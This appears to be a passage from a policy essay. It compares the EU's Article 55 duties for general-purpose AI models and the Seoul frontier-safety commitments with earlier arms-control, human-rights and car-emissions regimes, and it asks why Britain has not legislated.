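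Delegation also changes how exceptions work. Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and no court reviews that decision. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions, but judges supervise their use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses on careless rivals began like the treaty withdrawal clauses, because each company would decide for itself when they applied. If the AI Office enforces its view that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances, they will become harder to use even if their wording stays the same.

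### Where the AI case departs from the pattern

The carmakers made a pledge, fell short and then faced a law. But the EU had settled the duties in Article 55 before the Seoul summit, so AI companies' failure to publish frameworks can't explain those duties.

The two cases also differ in which governments were involved. The Commission recognised the carmakers' pledge, monitored it and proposed the law that replaced it. Britain and South Korea brokered the Seoul commitments, but the EU wrote the code, and nobody in Brussels was responsible for checking whether the companies kept promises they had made to other governments.

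Britain is therefore a better test of the pattern, since it helped broker the pledge and then promised a law to build on it. The law has still not appeared, even though eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish a framework. Visible failure was evidently not enough to prompt legislation, perhaps because ministers worried more about losing access to American models than about the consequences of the missing frameworks.

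Lawmakers cut back the due diligence directive before it took effect, but the EU's duties for AI models have so far avoided such cuts because the Digital Omnibus did not change them. Those duties are already in effect, but the history of the car rules suggests that companies will keep asking lawmakers to reduce them.
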